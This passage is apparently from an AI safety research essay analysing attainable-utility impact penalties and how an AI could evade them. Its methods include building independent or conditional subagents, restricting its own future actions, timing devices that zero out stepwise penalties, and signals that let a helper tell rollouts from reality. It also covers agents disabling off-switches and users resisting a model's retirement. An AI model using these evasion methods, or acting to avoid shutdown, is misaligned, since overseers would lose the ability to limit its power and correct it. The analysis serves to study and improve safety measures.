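In the corridor world, the second robot needs no intelligence, since it only goes straight. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling down the corridor could take its place. A penalty that included what the second robot could have done at the red button would be hard to define, because it is unclear what it would mean for a boulder to have decided to turn south. The laws of physics determine that both go past the button, the boulder because of its momentum and the robot because of its program.

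*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat isn't one either, because it would keep switching on the heater in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

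By this test, Armstrong's second robot is like the thermostat. With its program fixed, it would go straight whatever the buttons did. But if the red button had been the one that gave the reward, the first robot would have programmed the second to turn south. The two robots together pass the test, which fits the intuition that the second robot's abilities are an extension of the first's. A boulder would pass in the same way if the AI had aimed it down the corridor, but not if it had broken loose by itself.

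Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, doubt that any such test can avoid arbitrary choices. The tester must first decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of an action, which goals are meaningful and which changes of behaviour count as adapting. If these choices are loose enough, a rock counts as having the goal of rolling downhill. If they are right, a designer who wanted to count the helper's unused abilities would have to decide what is a helper and what is part of the environment before computing anything.

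AUP avoids the problem by treating robots, boulders and guards alike, and the corridor world shows the price of that simplicity.

### Giving up control

The loophole requires the AI to give up some control. If the second robot obeyed shouted orders, the first would incur the full penalty of 0.47 when the second passed the red button, so the second would have to take the long corridor to avoid that penalty.

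This can put the AI at a disadvantage, because it can't correct a mistake in the program or call the helper back when circumstances change, so it has to foresee whatever the helper will meet. That is easy in a grid with two buttons. On a long task in a changing world, an AI that isn't very good at foresight would often do better with a helper it could redirect, and then AUP would count the helper's abilities. But the AI doesn't have to give up all control. If the second robot obeyed every order except those that would take it to the red button, the value for the red button would still be 0.43.

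Losing control of a helper may be worse for people than for the AI. Turner defended measuring the AI's ability, rather than ours, on the grounds that people can correct the AI. But if the AI has started a helper that no longer responds to it, correcting the AI does not stop the helper. An AI under this penalty would have a reason to prefer helpers that nobody can stop through it.

### From limiting ability to limiting outcomes

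The penalty can still constrain the second robot. Armstrong also considers a world in which the red button lies in the corridor, so that any robot going that way must step on it. As soon as the second robot sets off, the first robot can get the red button pressed by waiting. The first robot's attainable utility rises from 0.48, with 7 moves to go, to 1 when the second robot reaches the button. The penalties along the way add up to 2.25 before discounting, while the task is worth at most 1. If the penalty has a substantial weight, the second robot has to take the longer route.

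This restriction is general because the attainable utility of a goal is the best the AI could do for it, which can't be lower than the reward that the AI and its helpers will actually produce for that goal. If the penalty holds the AI's attainable utility for the red button at 0.43, the expected reward from the red button can't exceed 0.43, whoever presses it.

So a penalty that limits what the AI is able to do limits only what the helper actually does. Armstrong illustrates this by changing the auxiliary reward so that it is given only if a robot stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. The second robot, the helper, can now walk straight across, pausing on the button for one extra turn. It never receives the reward, so there is nothing to penalise. The first robot can't avoid the penalty this way, because its attainable utility is calculated as if it would pursue the auxiliary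 reward from then on. A robot pursuing that reward wouldn't pause for the extra turn, so the first robot is penalised just for approaching the button.

How much protection remains depends on the auxiliary goals. Armstrong compares the remaining limit to "twenty billion questions", a proposal under which an AI must leave a very long list of variables in the world unchanged. That would be a strong restriction if the list contained most things people care about. But AUP's auxiliary goals can be random because they are meant to measure ability, and random goals are much less useful as a list of outcomes to avoid. For example, a helper that uses a master key to open one door may affect none of the listed outcomes.

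A commenter on *Appendix* disputed the comparison and suggested an auxiliary set of all weighted sums of the pixels in the AI's camera. This set does not look much like a list of questions about the world, but it would probably do little to restrain an independent helper. The helper could do anything out of the camera's view, as long as it left the AI as able as before to produce any camera image.

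A large auxiliary set gives the helper many outcomes to avoid, and Armstrong acknowledges that the restrictions multiply outside toy examples. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* offers two replies. First, the helper may itself be intelligent, and so able to respect many restrictions at once, which a boulder could not do. Second, the AI doesn't need a penalty of zero. An AI that does anything useful will probably incur some penalty, so a helper is worth building if it lowers the total penalty. The second reply seems stronger because it doesn't depend on the helper being intelligent.

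### People as independent helpers

An AI can't fix a person's program and attach the legs last. People usually count as agents under the test in *Discovering Agents*, because they adapt when they learn that their actions will have different results. We can sensibly ask what the guard would have done if he had wanted D open, but AUP still leaves out his unused abilities, just as it leaves out the boulder's.

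People are also less reliable than robots. *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap* cites reviews which found that about half of people who intend to adopt a healthier habit, such as exercising more, fail to do so. If the guard were just as likely to break a promise to open E, the promise would be worth 0.45 to the AI, while a robot's program would be worth 0.9. The AI could recruit more people. If four people each had an independent 50% chance of keeping their word, at least one would open the door 94% of the time.

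Persuasion fades as well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did, but only about 14% of its effect on people's attitudes remained when the researchers contacted them again. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to donate. An AI could plausibly rely on a persuaded person for something that needs doing once and soon, like opening a door or making a payment. For a longer project, it would have to keep persuading them, so they would not be an independent helper. The AI's Q-values would reflect its influence over that person, at least to the extent that it could use that influence to pursue the auxiliary goals.

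Some evidence suggests that it may not extend that far. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared several ways for an AI to argue for a cause, and found no correlation between how much they changed people's attitudes and how much they changed what people did. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds but the worst way to get them to sign a petition. The researchers did not test whether those who signed became more willing to do other things for the AI. But if an AI can get people to act without changing their general outlook, the guard who opens E but is no more willing to open D is a realistic case.

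Some people help an AI for reasons of their own. When OpenAI moved to retire its model GPT-4o, users campaigned to keep it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) attributes their resistance to emotional attachment and to relying on the model for work, and finds that having no choice turned complaints into protest. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), about 11% of the discussion concerned collective action, such as petitions. Supporters like these don't need instructions from the model, and they might well ignore a request to stop.

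AUP would handle this kind of help comparatively well, because a lower chance of shutdown raises nearly every auxiliary value. In the earlier example of an operator deciding whether to switch the AI off, a campaign that cut the chance of shutdown from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise the value from 5.5 to 6.4, so an action that started the campaign would incur a penalty of 0.9. However, attachment usually grows over many conversations, and each would account for only a small part of that increase. A campaign for something the AI's task required might not change the auxiliary values at all if it had no effect on the AI's survival.

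People's unpredictability has one effect in AUP's favour. Suppose the building has 48 doors besides D and E, each with its own auxiliary goal, and the AI has no way to get them opened. A robot with the master key and a fixed program will open only E, so the 48 values stay at zero. A human guard might change his mind. If he has a one-in-a-thousand chance of opening each of the other doors on the next step, each value rises by 0.0009, and together they add 0.04 to the penalty. That is less than a tenth of the penalty for winning his loyalty, but all of it comes from doors he will probably never open. An AI trying to keep its penalty low would therefore prefer the most predictable helper.

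The formula also doesn't account for whether the AI is responsible for what a person does. A commenter on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* imagined a couple, Alice and Bob, whose son Carl breaks a vase. Whether the parents are responsible depends on Carl's age and many other things, and the commenter thought that robust penalties would need some of that detail. The reply was that responsibility is a red herring in measuring impact. That is correct for AUP as it stands, because if the AI gives Carl a hammer and he breaks the vase, the penalty depends only on what the AI can achieve afterwards. This has some merit, since an AI penalized for everything people could do with what it gave them would have a reason not to teach or lend them anything.

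## Helpers whose behaviour depends on choices the AI never makes

Some helpers watch the AI and act differently depending on what it does. Suppose a fast robot works on the AI's task as long as the AI sits still, but will take itself apart as soon as the AI sets off for the red button. The AI never sets off, so the robot keeps working. But the Q-value for the red button is calculated for the case where the AI does set off, and in that case it has no robot to help it.

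### A hypothetical change of goal

A Q-value for an auxiliary goal is calculated as if the AI dropped its task after the next action and pursued that goal instead. For objects such as latches and boulders, this is a fair guide to what the AI can do, because a latch works the same way whatever the AI's goal is. But another agent may notice the change of goal and respond to it, so a correct Q-value can still be a poor guide to what that agent is doing for the AI now.

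Let π be a policy the AI might follow, σ(π) what the helper does if the AI follows it, and v_R(π, σ(π)) the reward for goal R that the two would produce together. Then

V_R = max over π of v_R(π, σ(π))

If the AI actually follows policy π₀, the helper's actual behaviour is σ(π₀). But V_R usually depends on how the helper would behave if the AI instead followed the policy that is best for R. The helper's actual behaviour affects V_R only if it would produce more of R than the AI could get by pursuing R.

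Conditional behaviour isn't unusual, since the guard who opens door D on request also responds to the AI. The penalty fails when the helper's response to a change of goal leaves the Q-value unchanged.

### Why the two Q-values can be equal

A commenter on Turner's 2018 essay had already sketched the idea. In the example, an AI tries to maximise its own goal while keeping its ability to pursue a second goal and gaining no ability to affect a third. It builds a powerful agent that works for the AI's own goal but would switch to the second if the AI asked.

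Armstrong, in *Subagents and impact measures*, a series of essays begun in 2020, examines how an AI could get around impact penalties in such ways. Armstrong's general proof from that year supposes that the AI can build and start the helper in a single action, here called "build". It makes four assumptions:

- The AI can make its policy visible to the helper.
- The helper can take itself apart, which leaves the world as it would have been if the AI had idled.
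- The helper has some useful course of action that would yield no more of any auxiliary goal R than Q_R(s,∅), even if the AI joined in later.
- On the next turn only, the helper follows a fixed rule. If the AI starts pursuing an auxiliary goal, the helper takes itself apart. Otherwise it begins the useful course of action.

Now let W_R be what the AI would get for goal R if it pursued R straight after building, and U_R the most that R could yield if the AI let the helper go ahead. An AI that cared only about R would pick the better of the two, so

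Q_R(s, build) = max(W_R, U_R)

If the AI pursues R, the helper disappears and the AI carries on as though it had idled, so W_R = Q_R(s,∅). By the third assumption, U_R is no larger. Therefore

Q_R(s, build) = Q_R(s,∅)

This holds for every auxiliary goal, so the penalty for building the helper is zero. The AI can then idle forever, which incurs no penalty under the stepwise baseline, while the helper acts without restriction.

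The AI avoids the penalty mainly because the helper follows a fixed rule and can see whether the AI has made the choice the rule depends on. Suppose the guard intends to lock door D permanently. If he will lock it whether or not the AI asks for D, the AI's value for D drops from 0.27 to 0, and the AI incurs a penalty of 0.27 for giving him the key. If he instead waits one step and locks the door only if the AI doesn't ask for D, the value stays at 0.27 and there is no penalty. The AI doesn't ask, so the guard still locks the door, one step later.

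The third assumption leaves one restriction. As a commenter on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* put it, the helper should be slightly worse at the auxiliary goal than the AI would be itself. If opening door E is an auxiliary goal, a helper that is certain to open it still raises the goal's value from 0 to 0.9, as the guard with the master key did. The helper's rule makes no difference, because an AI that wanted E open would let the helper carry on. This restriction is easy to meet when the goal has nothing to do with the task and hard when the two are nearly the same, which is why Turner later tried measuring ability with the primary reward.

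The other assumptions can be less demanding than they look. The helper doesn't have to dismantle itself if it can help or hinder the AI by the right amount. Suppose the guard could give the AI a value of 0.72 for door D by cooperating fully, or 0 by refusing. If he would cooperate with probability 0.375, the value is 0.375 × 0.72 = 0.27, the same as before. A conditional helper also sees which auxiliary goal the AI has turned to and needs a suitable response only to that one, whereas an independent helper has to leave all the auxiliary goals undisturbed at once.

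Armstrong also concluded from this that the penalty could push the AI towards building an intelligent helper. Most actions shift the auxiliary values a little in ways the AI can't fine-tune. A helper could cancel those shifts, so building one might be the best way to keep the penalty low.

### The toy worlds

In the corridor world, the AI can give the second robot a very short program: do nothing for two turns, then act freely. The pause alone doesn't seem to be enough, because the red button is 8 moves away and the second robot could still block the AI's path after the two turns. In a reply to a commenter, Armstrong adds the missing condition that the second robot gets out of the way if the first one starts moving.

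Commenters worried that the definition was circular, because what the helper does depends on which of the AI's actions is best for R, which in turn depends on what the helper does. Armstrong answered that the AI wrote the helper's program and so knows how it will react, and that the AI could even let the helper read its mind. Another commenter objected that the usual formalism doesn't allow mind-reading, because it keeps an agent's mind separate from its environment. But the corridor world doesn't need mind-reading, because walking towards the red button is a good enough signal, and the second robot can respond to it without knowing what it means.

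The world with the glowing squares contains a harsher case. The AI is two moves from a square that would let it teleport, so it could press the red button on its third turn. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, its attainable utility is 0.73. A helper that can already teleport commits to pressing the button two turns after the AI asks. If asking takes a turn, the button is still pressed on the third turn, so the attainable utility is the same. The helper can then dismantle the AI, as long as the AI can still ask. As *Appendix* notes, the AI never asks, but the possibility still counts in the penalty.

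In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong describes an extreme case of this, in which an AI sits in a box inside its own helper. The helper promises to obey the AI's orders in certain circumstances that will never arise. The AI stays silent, and the helper is in effect the same AI with fewer restrictions.

### Restricting one's own future actions

None of this really depends on a second agent. Armstrong argues more generally that the penalty depends on what the AI could do in future, so the AI can evade it by restricting its own future actions. For example, if the first robot fixes its legs so that it can't turn while walking, it can take the short corridor straight past the red button without becoming any more able to press it.

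A permanent restriction works best when the penalty counts only increases. Under the usual rule, the robot would also incur a penalty for the ability it lost, but it could avoid this with a lock that opens late. If the robot is one move from the red button but its steering stays locked for seven turns, the button is still eight turns away and the value is still 0.43.

Turner described a machine of this kind in 2020, for an AI whose only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on. The machine monitors the AI's behaviour, and if the AI begins to put its own survival first, the machine keeps the AI's chance of surviving at its original level. The AI could then gain a great deal of power over people without changing its measured ability to survive. Turner largely agreed with Armstrong's general statement, and wondered whether some other design would give the AI no reason to restrict itself.

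An AUP agent can gain by giving up options, because its options also determine its penalty, whereas an agent that only maximises reward never gains this way. Armstrong later wrote two more essays on the inconsistency this creates between an agent's present and future preferences. One reviewer pointed out that such an agent can be modelled mathematically if the state records whether its actions are restricted. The agent is then consistent, but its reward depends on whether it has restricted its own actions, which no designer would want.

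### Building the helper step by step

The proof assumes that the AI builds the helper in one action. In practice it would take many, and Armstrong called this the part of the argument most open to criticism. As in the corridor world, the AI has to fix the helper's program early, or the Q-values might rise while it could still reprogram the helper for another goal. Construction also uses up materials, and the helper would have to compensate the AI for them in the hypothetical case. For the general case, Armstrong argued only that nobody had proved it impossible, so a superintelligent AI could probably find a way.

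A trick described in the comments on Turner's 2018 essay makes this more plausible. Suppose an AI could seize control of everything in 100 steps, and would do that first whatever its goal. It switches on a device that monitors it for those 100 steps. If the AI never idles, the device delays it by one step at the end. If the AI idles once, it has already lost a step, and the device does nothing. Either way, it gains control after 101 steps. At each point in the plan, acting and idling therefore lead to the same attainable utility, and the penalty is zero. Switching on the device does incur a penalty, because the AI loses one step in total, but it is very small. With γ = 0.996, the AI's attainable utilities fall by about 0.4%. Turner later credited Ofer, a commenter, with first pointing out this kind of loophole.

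This trick shows that a long construction can have a total penalty close to zero even though its result is enormous. It works only if the AI can make or find the device with little effort and the same plan is the best start for all the auxiliary goals. If a different first step served some goals better, idling and acting would no longer be equally good for those goals.

### How much the helper is constrained

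Flo, who reviewed the argument for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, doubted that having to keep balancing the original AI's attainable utilities would constrain a powerful helper only mildly. Flo also suggested that much of an AI's ability might lie in building helpers. If a specialised helper for each auxiliary goal were easier to build than a general one, building the general one might lower the AI's attainable utility for all of those goals, and the penalty would rule it out.

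Armstrong replied that the balancing follows from the helper's aim and needs no separate promise. Like the AI, the helper aims to maximise the primary reward minus the penalty, but the penalty still refers only to the AI. The helper can therefore grow as powerful as it likes, and if the AI's attainable utilities drift, it can strengthen or weaken the AI to bring them back. Flo objected that weakening the AI should incur a large penalty unless it was reversible. A later reply in the thread cited the general proof, in which the helper must respect the constraint only on its first action.

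For the stepwise baseline, that answers the point about weakening the AI. On the step when the AI starts the helper, the Q-values are calculated as if the AI then turns to an auxiliary goal, in which case the helper leaves it alone. If the helper takes the AI apart later, the AI is idling at the time, so its action is the same as the baseline. Flo's point about specialised helpers is stronger. If the AI could have built a good helper for door D, Q_D(s,∅) already includes that possibility, and the general helper has to match it. A very capable helper could, but a modest one might not.

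### People and institutions

A human helper would have to notice when the AI's goal changes, respond by about the right amount and keep to that response. The guard can't observe the AI's goal, but he can tell a request to open D from a request to open E. That may be enough, since a change of goal matters to him only when the AI asks him for something.

The guard doesn't have to match his old behaviour exactly to remove most of the penalty. Suppose a building has 50 doors, each with its own auxiliary goal, and the guard has always opened any of them on request with probability 0.3. If the AI won his complete loyalty and the probability rose to 0.8, its reward would fall by 1.12 at the default λ, as before. If he became loyal only in matters that concern the AI's task, and tried to treat every other request as he always had, his probability of opening each door might still be off by 0.05. The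 errors would add up, because the penalty ignores their signs, but the reward would fall by only 0.11, about a tenth as much.

People may also behave like this without anyone arranging it. Staff who trust an AI with its assigned work would probably become suspicious if it dropped that work and started asking them to open unrelated doors. Some would refuse, and some would report it. Their trust in the AI's assigned work could grow for years without increasing its ability to get anything else from them. In that case, the penalty would miss the AI's influence because of the staff's ordinary, sensible caution.

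Unlike a robot with fixed wiring, however, a person can be persuaded, which works in AUP's favour. The Q-value is calculated as if the AI would disguise its request whenever it could gain by doing so. Suppose that half the time it could persuade the guard that opening D was part of its task, or get him to drop the distinction. He would then open D with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. The Q-value would be 0.495, and the penalty for winning his loyalty would be 0.225, half of what it would be if his help had no limits. The more easily the AI could deceive him, the more of his loyalty the penalty would count.

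Institutions are somewhere between the guard and the robot. A purchasing department can have a written rule that it will pay for anything the project needs and that all other requests share the same small budget as last year. The rule is more exact than a guard's habits, and a clever conversation is less likely to change it. If the AI could get the rule changed by applying to a committee, the larger budget would still count towards its attainable utility, discounted for the delay. With γ = 0.996, a delay of 100 steps leaves 67% of the value. With γ = 0.9, it leaves almost nothing, so the rule would hide the department's help from the penalty about as well as fixed wiring would.

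## How the choice of baseline changes what is counted

Most of the helpers described so far escape the penalty because the comparison restarts at every step. Once a helper is at work, its actions also happen in the branch where the AI idles, so its actions cancel out. The starting-state and inaction baselines keep an older point of comparison, so the penalty still counts what the helper does, along with many things that people do for their own reasons.

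It is easiest here to compare situations directly. The guard still opens door D for three requests in ten, so the AI's attainable utility for D is 0.3 whenever it could ask him at once. (The earlier figure of 0.27 is the same value one step later.)

### The world as it was at the start

Suppose the guard retires and his successor ignores the AI. The value for D drops to 0. Under a starting-state baseline, the AI incurs a penalty of 0.3 on every step, or 3 in total at γ = 0.9, although it had nothing to do with the retirement. It could have avoided the penalty by talking the guard out of leaving. Under the usual rule, the AI would also incur a penalty if the successor were friendlier than the guard, and it would then have a reason to annoy him.

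In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues built a test world for this problem, a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it touches the dish. An agent with an attainable-utility penalty and a starting-state baseline took the dish off the belt, because it would lose some of the options it had at the start once the customer had eaten. It left the dish alone with either inaction baseline.

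*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defines this kind of interference exactly. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed and only the reward or penalty for side effects left, it can do better than its default policy, such as doing nothing. An AI with no task would still take the customer's sushi under the starting-state baseline, but it would idle under the other two, since idling throughout incurs no penalty there.

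### The world after one idle step

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, a helper can do a lot while the AI does nothing. Armstrong illustrates this with a world in which a robot can reach a red button only by teleporting from a glowing square.

If the auxiliary reward for the red button is Ω and the first robot is k moves from the nearest square, the robot's attainable utility is Ω·γ^(k+1). For example, it is 72.9 when Ω = 100, γ = 0.9 and k = 2. The designer can make Ω as large as necessary.

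If the robot steps towards the square, the value rises to 81 and the penalty is 8.1. The next step raises the value to 90, for a penalty of 9. Becoming able to teleport therefore brings a total penalty of 17.1, before any weighting or scaling, for a task worth at most 1.

Sending a second robot to teleport to the blue button incurs no penalty, because the first robot's value stays at 72.9. The second robot could even press the red button afterwards without penalty, provided it would not get there sooner than the first robot could have. Its plans would then not raise that value on the step when the first robot switched it on, and no later step could incur a penalty.

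In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong points out that every other penalty that measures a distance between the actual state and the stepwise baseline is also zero when the AI idles, because the two states are then identical. (In a random world, two idle futures can differ, so a penalty that compared actual outcomes would partly measure chance.) Measuring a long list of facts about the world instead of the AI's abilities doesn't help, because a helper could change every fact on the list while the AI idled, and the penalty would still be zero.

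The step that starts the helper can still incur a penalty, as it did when the guard with the master key was about to open D. But Q-values measure how well the AI could do if it turned to the auxiliary goal immediately, so they don't reflect anything it could still prevent in time.

Suppose the AI lends the guard a welding torch, and ten steps later he welds door D shut. When the AI lends the torch, it could still ask him to open D at once, so the value is 0.3 with or without the loan. By the time he welds the door, the weld is in both branches, so the AI permanently loses the use of D without ever incurring a penalty.

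### Idling for longer before comparing

The 2019 planning agents make longer comparisons, called inaction rollouts, which are meant to catch delayed effects like this. In the standard example, the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is still intact on the next step, and by the time it breaks, the stepwise baseline already includes the breakage. In a rollout, the vase breaks only in the branch where the agent acted before idling.

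In the 2018 formulation, Krakovna and colleagues take a weighted average over all later points:

RV_R(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ over k of γ^k · V_R(s_k)

Here s_k is the state after k further idle steps. If the AI keeps the torch, the rollout value for D is 0.3. If it lends the torch, the value is 0.3 for the first ten terms and 0 afterwards, which averages 0.195, so the penalty for lending is about 0.105. The planning agents that Turner and colleagues tested in 2019 compare outcomes at only one later point, time step 9, so they would just miss the weld.

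The average has its own weakness, because a gain at one time can cancel a loss at another. If the torch pleased the guard so much that he would open D for 46 requests in 100 until he welded it, the two rollout values would be equal and the penalty would be zero. Armstrong describes a stricter version that takes the difference at each point before summing, which would give a penalty of about 0.21.

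A commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* thought that rollouts would restrain a helper fairly well, because anything the helper does while the AI idles appears in the rollout. Only a helper that achieves none of the auxiliary rewards would escape the penalty, and the designer can choose rewards that any helper would achieve. The commenter's example was a reward for reaching any state except the one before the helper existed. That reward would probably add little to an attainable-utility penalty, because the AI could change the state by itself one step later, so the helper would bring the reward forward by only a single step.

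Armstrong agreed that rollouts make a difference. They turn the stepwise baseline into something close to an inaction baseline that starts when the AI creates the helper. But building a helper may still be the way to do the task with the smallest penalty, for a reason the commenter gave. If an AI driving along a winding road idled at a bend, the car would crash, so every turn of the wheel changes the future a great deal compared with idling. With rollouts, the AI incurs a penalty at each bend just for staying on the road. If it instead starts a separate driving system and idles, it incurs a penalty only once.

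A helper may also be able to tell a rollout from reality. It can't if the AI really idles, because the AI idles in the rollout too. Armstrong suggested that the AI could instead take some other action with almost no effect, as a signal. Suppose the AI blinks a lamp on every step, and the helper works only while the lamp is blinking. If the blinking stops, the helper restores the AI's abilities to what they would have been without the helper. Every rollout contains idle steps, so in every rollout the helper restores those abilities. In reality the AI keeps the lamp blinking, so the helper never does. This requires a powerful helper with very good control over the AI's abilities, which is also the kind that most needs restraining.

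Rollouts can also overstate the effect of ordinary dealings with people. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that an agent in an inaction rollout can jump but can't prepare to land, because it does nothing after its first action. Similarly, if the AI promises to pay the guard next week, in the rollout it then does nothing and never pays. The guard would feel cheated and might open D for only one request in ten, so the AI incurs a penalty for breaking a promise it means to keep. Lindner and colleagues would prefer rollouts in which the agent follows its actual policy. This would fix the problem with the promise, but it would change little for an AI that had already handed its task to a helper, because that AI's actual policy is to idle.

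### The world in which the AI never acted

Under the inaction baseline, the AI is penalized 0.3 on every step once the guard has welded the door, because in the comparison world it could still ask him to open D. Discounted to the moment of lending, these penalties add up to about 1.05, ten times the penalty from the rollout.

In the world with the glowing squares, the second robot is no longer completely free. If it is one turn from pressing the red button and about to press it, the first robot's attainable utility is 90 instead of 72.9, so the penalty is 17.1. But if the second robot won't press the button or take orders to do so, the first robot's attainable utility stays at 72.9. The second robot can then learn to teleport without a penalty, even though the designer introduced the red button to stop robots from acquiring that power.

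A penalty that doesn't refer to any particular agent, such as twenty billion questions, has no such gap. Twenty billion questions uses a long list of variables that describe the world. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) suggests the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, among others. The penalty is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of the variables' values. If the AI has a broker move the Shanghai index, the closing number changes by as much as if the AI had placed the trades itself.

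The comparison world also contains people, who would react to an AI that did nothing. Turner raised this in 2018 in *overcoming clinginess in impact measures*. If an expensive AI sat idle, its developers would probably conclude that the design had failed and try another, so the baseline might contain a different AI that is running. Armstrong and Levinstein define their baseline slightly differently, as a world in which the AI was never switched on. They pass the starting signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, and seal the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is running. They concede that people would probably try again to switch it on, and leave this problem to further methods.

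### Gains, losses or both

Under the inaction baseline, which kind of helper brings the AI the smaller penalty depends on whether the penalty counts gains in ability, losses or both. Suppose the AI controls a faulty electric lock on door D that opens for three commands in ten, and it hands the controls to a guard. If the guard ignores the AI afterward, the AI's attainable value for opening D falls from 0.3 to 0, so a penalty on gains is zero and a penalty on losses is 0.3. If he opens D whenever the AI asks, the value rises to 1, so the penalty on gains is 0.7 and the penalty on losses is zero.

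A penalty on gains therefore gives the AI a reason to prefer helpers it doesn't control, such as the second robot in the corridor world, while a penalty on losses favours helpers that obey. Armstrong's example of a robot that gives away its only pair of legs shows why. The robot starts 15 moves from the red button, so its attainable utility is γ^15, or 0.21.

If the first robot gives up its legs to a second robot that ignores it, the first robot's value falls to 0 and it incurs a penalty of 0.21 on every step. It is also penalized if it programs the second robot to press the red button, because the button gives its reward only once. Afterwards the first robot has nothing left to achieve, while in the comparison world the reward is still available. To avoid the penalty, the first robot has to keep the second under its orders. As long as it could send the second robot to the red button within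 15 turns, there is no penalty, and it can order the second robot to the blue button instead.

The usual AUP rule takes the absolute value and so imposes both restrictions. In Armstrong's example, the first robot again has the only pair of legs and is 8 moves from the red button. Once the second robot has the legs, it must stay within 8 moves of the button and be ready to go there on command, but always take exactly 8 turns to arrive. Similarly, the guard with the lock controls would have to open D for exactly three requests in ten. Armstrong compares this to the ordinary case of someone who has to keep little cash on them without losing the ability to have more. They could spend what they had and carry a bank card.

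Relative reachability, the penalty that Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, counts only losses. It is the average reduction, compared with the baseline, in how easily the agent could reach each possible state of the world. The table below gives Armstrong's overall results for the three penalties. The stepwise column is for the baseline without rollouts, and the last column is for the inaction baseline.

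| Penalty | What it limits | Does a helper neutralise it under the stepwise baseline? | Does a helper neutralise it under the inaction baseline? | Could the AI build the helper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Changes in facts about the world | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Losses in the AI's own ability | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP | Gains and losses in the AI's own ability | Yes | Mostly | Probably |

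The "mostly" for AUP comes from the half of the penalty that counts gains. A helper lets the AI's side become stronger than the penalty was supposed to allow, but it doesn't let the AI become weaker. Armstrong concluded that helpers damage the purpose of AUP more than that of relative reachability, since AUP was meant to limit power and relative reachability was meant to keep the agent able to reach many states. That is fair, but relative reachability's penalty still works when there is a helper because it never counted gains, so it is no better at limiting power.

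Dropping the penalty on gains would also bring back the incentive to avoid shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents with the inaction baseline in a world with an off-switch. Agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalized for both gains and losses mostly left it alone.

### What the inaction baseline costs

The inaction baseline seems better for dealing with helpers, but it can make an AI undo good work. Krakovna and colleagues showed this with a vase that will break when it reaches the end of a conveyor belt. The agent earns its reward for taking the vase off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent incurs a penalty on every step that the vase stays whole. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive because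 it penalizes each action only once.

The problem is worse when people are involved, because a single good deed can change everything they do afterwards. A commenter on *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* considered an AI that deflects an asteroid that would have killed everyone. Nobody is alive in the comparison world, so all later human activity counts as a deviation, and the AI has an incentive to stop it.

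The guard's pay record is a milder case. Correcting it raises his compliance from 0.3 to 0.8. Under the inaction baseline, the AI incurs a penalty of 0.5 on every later step for D, or 5 in total at γ = 0.9. If it can restore the clerical error on the next step and lose his gratitude, it incurs the 0.5 only once. A designer who wants to limit the AI's influence might want it to give some up, but not by depriving the guard of a day's pay.

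An AI sometimes ought to undo what it has done. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. It then has no reason to close the door, because the vase would also break if it did nothing. The same applies to an AI that has started a harmful helper and could still call it back. Under the stepwise baseline, the harm is what happens by default, and the AI might even incur a penalty for preventing it. Under the inaction baseline, the AI has a reason to call the helper off if the harm affects its auxiliary values.

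For this reason the 2020 paper recommends running the baseline from the start. The designer can keep the agent from also undoing its task by rewarding it for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that the reward might be large enough to make the agent ignore later side effects, that some tasks have no final state, and that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to avoid shutdown. A compromise is to restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns reward for its task. That would remove the incentive to put the vase back, but everything a helper had done by then would become part of the new baseline.

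The inaction baseline also becomes less informative over time, because small differences between the actual world and the one where the AI did nothing grow, especially where people are involved. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he had apricots and not biscuits, and Alice wins. They argue that this shouldn't count as a high impact, since nobody could have predicted it, and they propose comparing probabilities instead of particular outcomes. It helps that attainable utilities are already averages over what might happen. But after the election the AI knows who won, and if the comparison uses that knowledge for the actual world and a forecast for the other, Alice's victory can change the values of many auxiliary goals for years. Lindner and colleagues warn that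 in a very sensitive world a heavily weighted penalty stops the agent from acting at all, while a lightly weighted one may fail to prevent real harm.

Neither kind of inaction is a sensible default for an AI that is already in control of something. Krakovna and colleagues note that if a car would crash whenever the AI driving it did nothing, the stepwise baseline doesn't penalize the AI for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Researchers have nevertheless continued to use the stepwise baseline, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* adopted it in 2025.

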